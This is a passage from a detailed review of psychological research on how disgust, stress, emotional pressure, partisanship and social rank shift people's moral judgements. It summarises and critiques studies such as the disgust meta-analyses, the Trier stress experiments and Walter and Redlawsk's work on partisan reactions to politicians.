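In *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025), Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini reached the opposite conclusion, that disgust does make moral judgements more severe. They found an average effect of 0.40, measured as Hedges' g, which is almost the same as d. The two teams had combined very different sets of studies.

| | 2015 meta-analysis | 2025 meta-analysis |
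|---|---|---|
| Studies | 50 | 101 |
| Correlational studies | None | 49 |
| Unpublished studies | 19 | None |
| What the studies measured | Moral judgements, recommended or actual punishment | Also religious and political attitudes, prejudice, guilt |
| Average effect | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| After correcting for publication bias | −0.01 | No correction |

The correlational studies matter most. They mostly measure how easily a person gets disgusted in general and how harshly that person judges. People who are more easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly, but this doesn't show that disgusting someone changes their verdict. Landy and Goodwin point out that conservatives tend to be more easily disgusted and, at least in some conditions, more punitive. Harsh judges may also notice more things that disgust them, such as other people's poor hygiene.

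Salvo and colleagues report separate averages of 0.54 for 40 studies of lasting sensitivity to disgust and 0.30 for 61 studies of temporary disgust. But if 49 studies were correlational and only 40 measured lasting sensitivity, at least nine of the 61 must be correlational too.

Their breakdown of 45 studies by type of manipulation is a better guide. The average effect was 0.41 for tastes, smells, pictures and other sensory stimuli (17 studies), 0.05 for dirty surroundings (7) and 0.00 for tasks or reminders to do with cleaning (21). Weighting these by the number of studies gives about 0.16, close to the 0.17 that Landy and Goodwin found in published experiments. This average is rough, and it combines manipulations as different as washing one's hands and smelling something foul. Still, the two teams' estimates for experiments seem much closer than their headline figures.

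When a study covered several kinds of wrongdoing, Salvo and colleagues gave priority to results for the kinds they associated with rule-based morality, where they expected disgust to matter most. Landy and Goodwin used each study's overall result instead.

Salvo and colleagues tested for publication bias, found no clear sign of it and made no correction. Their tests check whether smaller studies report larger effects. But the studies of lasting sensitivity to disgust had more participants than the studies of temporary disgust, about 280 on average compared with about 115, and also found larger effects. Combining the two could hide such a pattern. Salvo and colleagues also included Eskine's experiment with 57 people but not the replication with 1,137.

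The experiments therefore favour Landy and Goodwin's conclusion that incidental disgust has little or no effect on moral judgement. In the simple model of a stated answer, the effect of a bad smell or a bitter drink is part of the random variation, and probably a small part.

Haidt's broader claim could still be true, because the emotion that drives a judgement may be the one the act itself provokes. Some evidence counts against this version too. Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman asked people about cases in which somebody could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. Landy and Goodwin report that people's beliefs about which choice would do less harm predicted their verdicts better than their disgust and sympathy did. But people may also cite harm to justify a verdict they have already reached, as Haidt would expect.

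Researchers have also induced emotions other than disgust. According to *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, amusement has made breaking a moral rule seem more permissible, while "elevation", the uplift of witnessing goodness, has made it seem less permissible. Moods may also affect how far people follow others. Capuano and Chekroun describe two experiments by Ng and colleagues, with 212 and 331 students, in which recalling a grateful memory led to more conformity than recalling a joyful or neutral one. The students were judging colours and shopping, not moral questions. Given the problems with the disgust findings, all these results need large replications.

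### Stress on the person judging

Stress might affect moral judgements more than a bad smell does because it could change how people think. According to the *dual-process model*, associated with the psychologist Joshua Greene, utilitarian responses to a dilemma tend to need deliberate thought, while deontological responses come more quickly and emotionally. If stress uses up people's capacity for deliberate thought, stressed people should give fewer utilitarian responses.

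The usual way to induce stress is the Trier Social Stress Test, in which participants give a speech and do arithmetic in front of a committee. Youssef and colleagues gave people dilemmas after this test. *Anticipatory stress interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, by Starcke and colleagues, reports that Youssef's stressed participants gave fewer utilitarian responses to "personal" dilemmas, in which the agent harms someone directly. In their own experiment, Starcke and colleagues told 25 people they would have to give a speech and compared them with 25 who expected no speech. The people who expected to speak gave fewer utilitarian responses and took longer to decide. The extra time fits poorly with the idea that stress makes people rely on quick intuition.

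A deontological response may come from respect for the rule against killing or from reluctance to act. In *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations*, Li and colleagues used a statistical model that separates these motives from each other and from concern about consequences. They found that stressed people were more sensitive to moral rules.

These experiments had similar results, but so did the early experiments on disgust. A study with 25 people per group has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is large, about d = 0.8. If small studies are published mainly when they show an effect, several can have similar results even if there is little or no effect.

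A larger body of evidence also counts against the proposed explanation. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 results from 14,003 people who judged sacrificial dilemmas under conditions meant to change how much they deliberated, such as time pressure or a second task. The average effect was in the direction the dual-process model predicts but was not significant, even for personal dilemmas alone. Rehren did not study stress itself, but if rushing or distracting people has no clear effect on their answers, stress probably doesn't work by reducing deliberation.

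Another possibility is that stressed participants care more about how others see them. The Trier test puts people under strain in front of a committee that is assessing them, which could strengthen the worry about appearing utilitarian that Bostyn and Roets described. Researchers could check this with a stressor that involves no audience, such as holding a hand in ice water.

The preregistered evidence concerns stress that lasts for weeks. In *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*, Zou, Wu and Liu (2025) first reanalysed data from 197 students that had seemed to show that long-term stress makes people more reluctant to act in dilemmas. When they reduced the students' six-point ratings to approval or disapproval, they found a weak correlation in the same direction (r = −0.15). With the full ratings, the correlation weakened to −0.10 and was no longer significant.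 The original finding therefore looks fragile, although the two correlations differ only slightly.

Zou and colleagues then preregistered a new study of 208 adults in China and found no reliable link between stress and utilitarian answers (r = 0.07). A sample of that size would often miss a correlation weaker than about 0.19. The study also excluded anyone with a recent episode of acute stress, so the result is weak evidence about how someone would answer just after facing a hostile committee.

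Stress may affect everyday moral questions differently. *Everyday moral decision-making after acute stress exposure* reports an experiment with 40 young men in which stress made choices in everyday moral conflicts more prosocial. Acute stress may make people somewhat less willing to accept a sacrifice, but the evidence is too thin to say by how much, or whether this carries over to ordinary moral judgements.

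### Outrage in written comments

Unlike a bad smell, an outraged comment is about the case being judged, and unlike stress, it supports a particular verdict. In 2017, researchers at Duke University published two online experiments on such comments. They first tested the effect of learning other people's verdicts without any comment. American participants read a story in which either a family eats its dead pet dog or passengers on a sinking lifeboat sacrifice an overweight, injured man. They rated the act from 0 (completely acceptable) to 10 (completely condemnable). Before rating it, some read that 58 earlier participants (65 for the lifeboat) had found it condemnable, while others read that the same number had found it acceptable. Both statements were true, because the researchers left out how many people had disagreed.

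| Story | Participants | Told "acceptable" | Told nothing | Told "condemnable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family eats its dead dog | 302 | 5.80 | 6.26 | 7.09 |
| Lifeboat passengers sacrifice a man | 290 | 4.82 | 5.43 | 6.08 |

The two groups who saw a count differed by d = 0.39 for the dog and 0.42 for the lifeboat. The counts pushed the groups in opposite directions, so a single count moved people only about half as far. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no count.

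In the second experiment, about 500 people per story saw a count and a comment based on what earlier participants had written. Some comments were emotional, such as "Those barbaric passengers committed a horrible murder!" Others gave a reason, for instance that the passengers had no right to decide who should be thrown off. A *conformity index* measured how many points ratings moved from the no-comment average towards the view in the comment. Reasoned comments moved ratings by 1.09 points in the dog story and 0.86 in the lifeboat story, compared with 0.27 and 0.08 for emotional comments.

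The researchers had expected the reverse, and they thought Haidt's theory predicted it too. According to that theory, one person changes another's moral judgement mainly by changing what the other feels. The theory leaves some room for persuasion by reasons, but it gives no cause to expect reasons to work better than outrage.

The bare counts in the first experiment had moved ratings by about 0.65 and 0.63 points on the same index. An outraged comment may therefore have reduced the influence of the count beside it, perhaps because readers trusted the verdict less when it came with an outburst. However, the two experiments used different participants, and these gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

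The comparison between reason and emotion has weaknesses too. Other people rated the comments on seven-point scales and found the reasoned ones only slightly more rational than the emotional ones (4.71 against 4.13). The comments differed more in how emotional they seemed (4.20 against 5.67). The experiment may therefore be better evidence that outrage puts readers off than that good reasons persuade them. In at least the lifeboat story, the reasoned comment was also longer and gave readers more to consider. The experiment used only two stories and a handful of comments, so different wording could change the result.

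### Anger from people whose acceptance matters

Unlike the strangers behind those comments, an angry friend or colleague will know what a person answered and can withdraw their approval. In *On the social influence of emotions in groups*, Heerdink, van Kleef and colleagues (2013) describe coworkers who have agreed to look for a pizzeria. When one of them suggests an Asian restaurant instead, the others get annoyed. Heerdink and colleagues argue that the dissenter reads this anger as a warning of rejection and may give in to be accepted again.

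They tested the idea in five studies, with between 64 and 115 students in each. People whose disagreement met with anger felt rejected, while those who met with happiness felt accepted. What people did next depended on the situation:

- When another group was available, anger could lead dissenters to leave instead of giving in.
- Anger put pressure on people to conform only when they saw the situation as cooperative, not competitive.
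- In a cooperative group task, people who had met with anger contributed less than those who had met with a neutral or happy reaction.
- People on the edge of a group conformed more after anger than after happiness, but typical members did not.

The conformity in the last of these results was still present three weeks later, and feelings of rejection accounted for it. People were probably not just trying to get through an awkward moment. Their held judgement may not have changed, however, because someone who still wants to belong has a reason to keep agreeing. In a later paper, *Emotional reactions to deviance in groups* (2015), the same team found that each additional angry member made a dissenter feel more rejected.

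The theory is mainly about normative influence, but anger can also be informative. Heerdink, Koning and colleagues argue in *Emotions as guardians of group norms* that observers use other people's reactions to work out which rule someone broke. Anger suggests that the person violated someone's rights, while disgust suggests that they did something impure. Someone unsure whether an act is wrong might therefore take a friend's anger as evidence that it is.

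Van Kleef, in *Exploring the Social Nature of Emotion*, adds that other people's anger is more likely to make people correct their behaviour when they think the anger is appropriate and are willing and able to consider what it means. When they think the anger is inappropriate, their own emotional reaction matters more. This could explain why outrage from strangers in a survey had so little effect, while anger from a valued group can make people give in. The contrast is only suggestive, because the studies of anger in groups were not designed around moral dilemmas.

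People can also use emotion on purpose. *Emotions as Agents of Social Influence* (2014) cites reports of managers who feigned anger to influence their subordinates. Someone who wants a particular moral verdict could similarly feign hurt or tears, and the person judging may be unable to tell.

Written comments cannot show how well emotional appeals work face to face. Someone who reads "a horrible murder!" doesn't see the writer cry, has no relationship with the writer to protect, and can take as long as they like to answer. People also usually feel guilty about an answer only when it could let someone down. Capuano and Chekroun list two experiments, with 71 and 205 students, in which people conformed more face to face than through a computer, which suggests that written comments understate the effect of emotion. But neither experiment used moral questions or varied how upset the other people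 were.

An experiment on tears or guilt would need an actor to make the same request in the same words, calmly to some participants and in distress to others. Participants would answer in front of the actor and again later in private. If the distress changed only the answers given in front of the actor, that would suggest that participants had only wanted to comfort the actor or end the scene. An effect that lasted in private would be harder to interpret, because if the actor plays someone hurt by the act being judged, the tears are also evidence of how much harm it did, and a participant who takes them into account may be judging better. To measure pressure alone, the experiment would need the actor to be upset about the participant's answer and not about the act.

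## Judging one's own side and the other side

Even when calm, alone and under no pressure, people can judge the same act differently depending on who did it. Suppose a politician gives a public job to a supporter's son. A member of the politician's party may assume that the son was the best applicant, while an opponent assumes that it was a favour. They disagree about facts and motives, and might reach the same verdict if they agreed on those. A second party member may accept that it was a favour but see it as a minor fault, because serious corruption would make the whole party look bad. A third may privately think it as wrong as opponents do, but tell a pollster that it was fine. Giving a survey answer one does not believe, to support one's side, is called *expressive responding*.

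Charitable assumptions and a wish to protect the group's image both change the judgement a person holds, while expressive responding changes only the judgement they state.

### Arbitrary groups and political ones

In 2007, the psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno reported that sharing even a meaningless group with someone could make people judge that person more leniently. As Northeastern University (2007) described their experiment, each participant had to divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger, one easy and enjoyable and the other difficult and tedious. They could choose or let a random procedure decide, and about 88% chose the easy task for themselves. They then rated how fair they had been. Other participants rated somebody else who had done the same thing. Some believed that this person shared a trivial trait with them, some believed that the person didn't,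 and some knew nothing about the person.

Participants judged their own selfishness less harshly than a stranger's, a double standard that Valdesolo and DeSteno called moral hypocrisy. They were just as lenient towards someone who shared a trivial trait with them. But the experiment had only 76 participants across four conditions.

*Moral Hypocrisy* (Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel, 2024) reports a preregistered repeat of the experiment, run online with 610 Americans. The Association for Psychological Science article *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy* describes the procedure. Participants estimated how many dots were on a screen, and the researchers then randomly labelled them "overestimators" or "underestimators". Groups of four people with mixed labels met in a chat room to discuss belonging to their group, and everyone rated how much they valued their membership. They then learned that they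 or another participant would assign either an eight-minute picture puzzle or 20 minutes of hard logic problems.

The original pattern did not appear again. On average, participants thought that they themselves, their own group and members of the other group had assigned the tasks equally fairly. Only participants who identified strongly with their label favoured their own group.

A second experiment repeated this with 606 people, half Democrats and half Republicans, grouped by party instead of by the dots. This time they rated choices made by members of the other party as less fair than those made by members of their own, although handing out puzzles has nothing to do with politics. How strongly they identified with their party made no significant difference.

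These results are compatible because a gap between how people judge two groups can arise in two ways. *In-group favouritism* means judging members of one's own group more kindly than a neutral stranger, and *out-group derogation* means judging members of the other group more harshly than a neutral stranger. People who received a label a few minutes ago have no reason to dislike those with a different one. The label can only make them kinder to their own group, and only if they have come to care about it. Most people presumably haven't, so the average shows no bias. Democrats and Republicans have been hostile to each other for years, and even a weakly committed Democrat may expect a Republican to act unfairly. Robertson and colleagues suggest that derogation is typical of groups that compete for something only one can have, such as electoral power, or that fight over moral beliefs.

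FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the repeat as failed. This is correct for the claim that any trivial similarity earns leniency, but the failed repeat doesn't mean that group bias is absent. The result for strong identifiers is weaker evidence than the result for parties, because the researchers measured how much people valued their label and could not assign that level of attachment at random. People who valued their label more may also have differed in other ways.

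Moral disagreement alone may not be enough to make people hostile to the other side. In *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup*, Grigoryan, Seo and colleagues (2023) studied artificial groups that were based on moral beliefs and had no history of conflict. Sharing moral beliefs made people favour their own group more, but differing beliefs did not make them hostile to the other group. This suggests that hostility depends more on the history between two groups than on the disagreement itself.

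People in a 2024 study rated their political opponents as less moral even when those opponents had behaved fairly or kindly. *The Great Divide*, by McGarry, Shteynberg and colleagues, reports experiments with 1,070 American students and 402 online participants. They used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In PsyPost's *Experiments show political affiliation trumps fair play in moral evaluations*, one of the researchers writes that people who were only moderately liberal or conservative judged their opponents just as harshly. This fits Robertson and colleagues' finding that how strongly people identified with a party made little difference.

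### Party labels on politicians

Dividing up puzzles is a very minor wrong. For *Voters' Partisan Responses to Politicians' Immoral Behavior* (2019), Walter and Redlawsk asked 2,026 Americans about more serious ones in August 2017. They drew on *moral foundations theory*, which holds that people everywhere have moral intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (purity), but value them to different degrees. Each respondent read one short story in which a fictional politician violated one of these five foundations. The story described the politician as a Democrat or a Republican, or mentioned no party.

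Respondents then rated their emotions, and Walter and Redlawsk added up the ratings for six negative ones: anger, disgust, contempt, shame, anxiety and sadness. The paper gives the range of this total as 0 to 30, although six ratings from 0 to 4 can only add up to 24. The table, calculated from the published regression coefficients, shows how the party label changed the total compared with a politician of no stated party.

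| Respondents | Politician from own party | Politician from other party |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | −1.2 | +1.9 |
| Democrats | −0.7 | +0.6 |

People seem both to favour their own side and to judge the other side more harshly, though each figure could easily be off by a point. Walter and Redlawsk's coefficients suggest that Republicans condemned the other party more than Democrats did, although their paper describes the reverse. Democrats did react more negatively than Republicans to the violations in general.

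The labels push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so much of the bias would cancel out in a sample split evenly between the parties, but not in one drawn mostly from one party. This applies to samples of voters and of people who rate AI outputs.

Party affected judgements of every violation except the one involving authority. The authority story provoked the least emotion of the five, so it may have been too mild to show an effect.

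Walter and Redlawsk also measured how much each respondent valued the five principles. When the story named no party, people who valued a principle highly reacted significantly more negatively to its violation in six of ten comparisons. When it named a party, this was true in only two of twenty. People's principles therefore seem to affect their reactions less when a party is named. But respondents reported their values and their party after reading the story, which could have affected their answers.

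Answers to questions about moral values also depend on which group the questions mention. Voelkel and Brandt (2019), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, changed the standard questionnaire on the five principles so that its items referred to liberals, conservatives or middle-class people. PsyPost's *Ingroup versus outgroup thinking warps the moral principles of liberals and conservatives* reports that both group loyalty and real moral differences affected the answers.

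People can feel less angry at an ally without thinking the ally did less wrong. Redlawsk and Walter came closer to measuring judgements of wrongdoing in a later paper, *Partisan Differences in Voters' Desire for Punishment in Response to Politicians' Moral Transgressions*. Dolan (2024) reports in *Republican voters show leniency toward moral misconduct by party members, study finds* that they questioned 2,997 Americans in the last month of the 2020 presidential campaign. In one story a politician mocked a constituent with mental health problems, and in another a politician favoured supporters for jobs. Respondents said how far they agreed with punishments ranging from an apology to removal from office.

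For violations that respondents considered minor, Republicans wanted more punishment than Democrats did, but they wanted much less if the politician was a Republican. For violations that respondents considered moderate or severe, Democrats wanted more punishment, and the politician's party did not affect how much they wanted. Republicans rated the violations as less severe overall.

This doesn't show that Democrats were impartial. How severe an act seems is itself a moral judgement, and party loyalty may affect it. If Democrats saw the same act as less severe when a Democrat did it, comparing only acts they considered equally severe would hide their leniency.

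*Political Orientation and Moral Judgment of Sexual Misconduct* (Niemi, Stanley and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar imbalance in four studies with 4,828 Americans. Participants read real news articles or invented cases, then judged how far the accused person had caused the incident, was responsible for it and deserved blame. On every measure, conservatives were more lenient towards accused people who shared their politics. Liberals leaned the same way, but less strongly and not consistently. The political slant of the news outlet had no significant effect.

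The imbalance may be specific to a particular place and time. Walter and Redlawsk suggest that years of accusations against Donald Trump may have weakened Republicans' reactions to wrongdoing by politicians, though they could not test this explanation.

Some of the leniency may come from beliefs about what happened. Niemi and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Klar and McCoy in which both Democrats and Republicans were less likely to call a politician guilty of sexual harassment if he belonged to their party. People who disagree about his guilt may still think harassment is equally wrong.

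Partisans can also disagree about what would have happened if events had gone differently. In a review summarised by APS, Effron, Epstude and Roese argue that people imagine alternatives that justify the verdict they prefer. After the 2020 election, many Republicans thought that the COVID-19 pandemic would have gone much better under Trump, while Democrats thought it would have gone much worse. Nobody can check such a claim, so people can use it to justify praise or blame without contradicting any known fact.

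### Defensive pride

People who want to protect their group's image should be most biased when they feel that outsiders don't respect the group. Bocian, Cichocka and Wojciszke (2020) tested this in *Moral Tribalism* by measuring *collective narcissism*, the belief that one's group is exceptional and that others don't appreciate it enough. Ordinary identification, by contrast, is feeling attached to a group and glad to belong to it.

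In the first study, 185 Polish and British participants read an invented news story. A pub owner threw out foreign customers after another customer provoked an argument, and a prosecutor dropped the case against the owner. For some participants, the owner and the prosecutor were from their own country and the customers who were thrown out were foreigners. For others, these nationalities were reversed. Participants rated how moral the prosecutor's decision was on a five-point scale. A second study repeated this with 404 British people.

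On average, the prosecutor's nationality made no difference to ratings in either study, because two opposite biases cancelled out. People one standard deviation above the mean in collective narcissism rated their own country's prosecutor more favourably than a foreign one, by 0.46 points in the first study and 0.32 in the second. People one standard deviation below the mean rated their own country's prosecutor less favourably, by 0.50 and 0.42 points.

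The leniency of people high in collective narcissism fits the idea that they were defending the group's image. The harshness of those at the low end may be the *black sheep effect*, in which people condemn a wrongdoer from their own group more strongly than an outsider to distance themselves from the act. Both results have another possible explanation, because changing the prosecutor's nationality also changed the victims' nationality. Some participants may have been reacting to the treatment of their compatriots, or of foreigners, rather than to the prosecutor.

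Participants also filled in the collective narcissism questionnaire after reading the story. Reading about a foreign pub that threw out their compatriots might itself have made some of them feel that their nation gets too little respect.

Bocian and colleagues conclude that ordinary identification did not produce the same bias, but the results of their second study make this less clear. People who identified more strongly with Britain did favour the British prosecutor more. This pattern stopped being significant only when the analysis also included collective narcissism, which overlaps considerably with identification (r = .54).

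Two further studies used real decisions. Shortly after the US Senate confirmed Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court in 2018, 382 Democrats and Republicans read an article that covered an accusation of sexual assault against him, which he denied. They then rated the morality of the Senate's decision. Their ratings depended on their party, especially if they were high in collective narcissism about that party. In the last study, 711 Americans judged Trump's decision to remain an ally of Saudi Arabia after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Collective narcissism was more closely linked to their judgements when the researchers had drawn attention to America's national interest. This suggests that people defend their group's interests as well as its image.

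### Do partisans believe their own answers?

Any of these lenient answers could be insincere, and at least some partisan answers in surveys are. Schaffner and Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at the inaugurations of Barack Obama and Donald Trump and asked which crowd was larger. Trump's crowd was plainly smaller, but about 15% of Republicans chose it, compared with 4% of Democrats. Some of those Republicans probably knew that Obama's crowd was larger.

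Researchers usually test for expressive responding by paying people for correct answers, which shrinks partisan gaps on factual questions, sometimes substantially. They can't use this method for moral verdicts.

Yair and Schaffner (2022), in *Response Decoupling and Partisans' Evaluations of Politicians' Transgressions*, suspected that some people who are asked about a politician's misconduct instead answer whether they support the politician. A supporter may be willing to call the act wrong but not want that answer to count against the politician in general. The researchers therefore tried another method, which they call *response decoupling*. They first asked some respondents whether the act was relevant to the politician's performance or entirely unrelated to it. Supporters could answer "entirely unrelated" and then condemn the act.

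The researchers considered asking instead how much respondents liked the politician. They decided against it because someone who has just expressed support may feel a need to justify that support by excusing the act.

The first study took place in Israel in May 2020, after the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had hosted his son for the Passover meal despite pandemic rules against meeting anyone from another household. In the second, in the United States that summer, respondents judged either Trump, who had called one woman "horse face" and another "a dog", or Joe Biden, who had told a Black interviewer that anyone unsure whether to support him or Trump "ain't black". In the third, in late 2021, Americans judged the Republican congressman Matt Gaetz, who was under federal investigation over an alleged sexual relationship with a 17-year-old. He denied the allegation, and respondents judged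 how inappropriate his behaviour was if the allegation was true.

All ratings were on a seven-point scale of inappropriateness. The partisan gap is how much more harshly the politician's opponents rated the act than supporters did.

| Study | Respondents | Partisan gap without the extra question | Effect of the extra question on supporters | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, Netanyahu | 906 | 1.49 | +0.44 (p = .032) | −0.35 (p = .212) |
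| US, Trump or Biden | 2,172 | 1.14 | +0.12 (p = .398) | −0.24 (p = .228) |
| US, Gaetz | 1,000 | 0.38 | +0.03 (p = .875) | +0.10 (p = .680) |

Only the Israeli supporters became significantly more critical. When Yair and Schaffner combined the studies, the extra question made supporters harsher by 0.18 points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.38) and narrowed the gap by 0.15 points (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.42).

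The gap between 0.44 and 0.12 is well within what chance could produce in samples of this size, so there may be no difference to explain. If the technique did work better in Israel, Yair and Schaffner suggest this might be because Netanyahu's act was more closely related to his job, and because the Israeli election was already over, so his supporters had less to lose by criticising him.

The technique may have had little effect because most answers were already sincere. On this reading, Netanyahu's supporters really thought his Passover meal was less inappropriate than his opponents did. Yair and Schaffner lean towards this view, at least for a significant share of the gap between the two groups.

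On the other reading, the technique was too weak. One extra question doesn't penalise insincere answers. A supporter who has said the act is irrelevant to the politician's job may still refuse to criticise it, for fear of damaging the politician's standing. However, Yair and Schaffner point out that a single added question has substantially reduced partisan gaps in other studies.

The experiments do not show which of these readings is correct. The three gaps average about one point, so on the combined results the extra question could have removed two-fifths of the gap or none of it. Even a precise estimate of zero would show only that this technique did not change people's answers, not that the answers were sincere. A clear reduction would also have been ambiguous, because the extra question might have made people think about the act more carefully.

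The small gap in the Gaetz study may be more informative than the technique. Respondents were asked to suppose that the accusation was true, which removed the main fact they could have disputed, and Democrats and Republicans then nearly agreed. One would expect this if much partisan leniency comes from different beliefs about the facts. But the alleged act was the most serious of those studied, and ratings were so close to the top of the scale that there was little room for a gap.

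Evidence from other topics somewhat supports the view that people mean the judgements they state. A review by Graham, summarised by Poliscidata, found that expressive responding exaggerates partisan disagreement in surveys only modestly. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports a similar conclusion about partisan views of the economy.

The researcher quoted in that article adds that answers can be biased without being lies. People rarely have a ready-made opinion about the economy, so they put one together when asked, and loyalty may affect which facts come to mind. People could form a judgement of a politician's conduct in the same way. Their answer would be sincere, but they might judge the act more harshly if the question had not reminded them whose side the politician was on.

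## Status and power

A wrongdoer's rank can also change how people judge an act. People who are used to being looked up to may judge differently from those who are not, and people may give a moral opinion more weight when it comes from a boss or an expert.

"Rank" covers two things that studies often mix. *Status* is the respect a person receives from others, and *power* is control over resources or outcomes that matter to others. A retired professor may have plenty of status but no power, while a landlord whom every tenant dislikes may have plenty of power but no status. When an experiment describes somebody as an executive, participants probably assume that the person has both.

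### When the wrongdoer ranks high

In *Fall from Grace*, Kakkar, Sivanathan and Gobel use two 2009 nominees for the US cabinet to show how differently people can treat high-ranking wrongdoers. Tim Geithner and Tom Daschle had both failed to pay some of their taxes, and both said it was a mistake. Geithner became Treasury Secretary, but Daschle had to withdraw.

High status could lead people to judge a wrongdoer more leniently or more harshly. Hollander argued in 1958 that people who earn a group's good opinion build up a kind of credit, which lets them break its rules without penalty. But people also expect more of someone with high status, and may assume that person knew what they were doing.

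Experiments have found both more lenient and harsher judgements of high-status wrongdoers. As Kakkar and colleagues describe it, Polman, Pettit and Wiesenfeld found in 2013 that people punished high-status wrongdoers less than low-status ones when the act was ambiguous and could have been an honest mistake, but more when it was blatant. Fragale and colleagues had found in 2009 that people were harsher on high-status wrongdoers even for ambiguous acts, because they thought those acts were more deliberate. In a meta-analysis of jury decisions, defendants of higher social standing were less likely to be found guilty. However, high-status British members of parliament suffered more than low-status ones for the same alleged offence.

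The clearest recent evidence of harsh judgement concerns wealth. Álamo-Hernández, Sainz and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Judgments Across the Economic Divide*, told 289 people living in Spain about an invented country. In one version, its richest 5% earned 150 times as much as its poorest 5%, and in the other, 1.5 times as much. Participants then read a news article about crimes that either the country's rich or its poor often committed: tax fraud, taking bribes, scams, threats and theft. They rated, from 1 to 7, how serious, immoral and deserving of punishment each crime was. A second experiment repeated this with 401 people.

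| Experiment | Crimes by the rich | Crimes by the poor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, unequal country | 6.67 | 5.30 | 1.37 |
| First, equal country | 6.40 | 5.82 | 0.58 |
| Second, both countries together | 6.43 | 5.71 | 0.72 |

The gap in the second experiment was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for this field. Inequality widened the gap in the first experiment but not in the second. The second experiment was larger but not a stronger test, because its participants noticed the inequality less. Their ratings of how unequal the two countries were differed by 4.4 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.0 in the first.

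Álamo-Hernández and colleagues estimate that participants' much lower sympathy for the rich criminals accounted for 0.20 of the 0.72 points. The harsher ratings are not necessarily a bias, since many people would consider it morally relevant that a poor thief may need the money and a rich one does not. The crimes were blatant, so the results are consistent with Polman's finding that high status protects people only when the act is ambiguous.

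Two studies published in 2020 cast doubt on the idea that high status protects people from moral blame. They tested the theory that people judge acts partly to work out who would make a good partner or group member, which implies that people should make excuses for those who are valuable to the group. The studies used two well-known effects: people call a bad side effect more intentional than a good one, and their view of how much control somebody had over an accident depends on that person's values. High-status people received no *moral licence*, or extra permission to do wrong. But the participants judged intention and control, and leniency might still appear when people decide on a punishment.

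### Dominance, prestige and power

Kakkar and colleagues think the results conflict because people gain high status in two ways. *Dominance* is status gained by being assertive, controlling and intimidating. *Prestige* is status that others freely give to someone who has skills they admire and shares those skills. An ambiguous act looks deliberate and selfish when a dominant person does it, but a prestigious person gets the benefit of the doubt because they have *moral credentials*, a record of good behaviour.

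Differences in the kind of status studied would explain why the earlier experiments disagreed. Polman and colleagues defined status as respect, prestige and admiration. In one of Fragale's studies, participants saw the high-status person as more dominant and more selfish than the low-status one. But Kakkar and colleagues proposed this explanation after the results were known, so it needed new tests.

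The first study used records of 756 National Hockey League players over two seasons. The researchers measured how long players spent off the ice for minor penalties, which referees must call in a split second. They measured prestige as the part of a player's salary that his past performance, age, previous salary and pay relative to his teammates could not explain. For dominance, they used the width of each player's face relative to its height, since men with wider faces tend to be more aggressive. They counted well-paid players with wide faces as having status based on dominance.

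These measures are weak. Unexplained salary could reflect respect, but it could also reflect a good agent or a skill that the performance figures missed. More seriously, if wide-faced players are more aggressive, they may commit more fouls and so spend more time off the ice even if every referee is fair.

The other two main studies were experiments, which avoid this problem. One varied whether a group's leader behaved in a dominant or a prestigious way, and group members punished the dominant leader more for an ambiguous violation. The other varied dominance and prestige independently and found that judgements of intent and moral credentials helped to explain the difference. A difference between dominant and prestigious leaders does not by itself show that prestige protects anyone, because people might treat a prestigious leader like an ordinary person and be harsher only on the dominant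 one.

Another team has suggested that power and status affect moral judgements differently. In their four studies, 481 people read invented scenarios, 351 recalled real wrongs, 1,012 watched someone behave selfishly in an economic game, and 177 saw bullying in person. Participants felt more outrage at powerful wrongdoers and punished them more severely, but only for moral matters. The wrongdoer's status did not have this effect.

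The punishments were anonymous, so participants had no reason to fear the person they were punishing. This makes the studies good evidence of the judgements people hold, but the judgements they state may be quite different when a powerful wrongdoer can find out what they said. For example, an employee may privately think a manager's bullying is worse than a colleague's but not say so at work.

The two explanations overlap considerably. Dominance and wealth both often involve control over others, which would explain the harsh ratings of rich criminals. The 2020 studies also found that people saw dominant individuals, but not prestigious ones, as more effective at making things happen, which could make them seem more to blame. There is therefore fairly good evidence that people judge those who control others more harshly, but less evidence that they are lenient towards those who are merely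 respected. Leniency appeared in Polman's experiments on ambiguous acts but not in the 2020 studies, and the studies of power found that status made no difference.

Some of the harshness may be justified. A powerful person can usually do more damage and may be betraying the trust that came with the position. Even when an experiment holds the described act constant, participants may still reasonably assume that bullying hurts more when it comes from a boss.

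### When the judge ranks high

Leniency towards high status may depend on who is judging. In *Status and the Evaluation of Workplace Deviance*, Bowles and Gelfand (2010) asked 281 American adults with work experience to recall a time when others had looked up to them or a time when they had looked up to others. Participants then judged a man who had been posting personal letters and parcels at his company's expense. He was either a well-regarded executive with a long record of good performance or a little-known staff assistant. Participants rated how far they agreed, for example, that he should be punished or given the benefit of the doubt.

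People who had remembered being looked up to wanted to punish the assistant more than the executive (d = 0.59), while those who had remembered looking up to others wanted to punish the two men about equally (d = 0.10). The pattern was the same in a second experiment, with 174 people, that changed only an IT manager's professional reputation (d = 0.73 and 0.08).

Both groups of judges read about the same long record of good work, which could be a reasonable ground for leniency, but only one group gave it much weight. Bowles and Gelfand suggest that high-status people are protecting their privileges, perhaps without realising it. In a separate survey of 215 people, they had found that those who recalled high status were more comfortable with hierarchy and less concerned with following rules. However, that survey asked people how they would behave as an executive or as an entry-level employee,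 so the answers may only show what people think executives are like.

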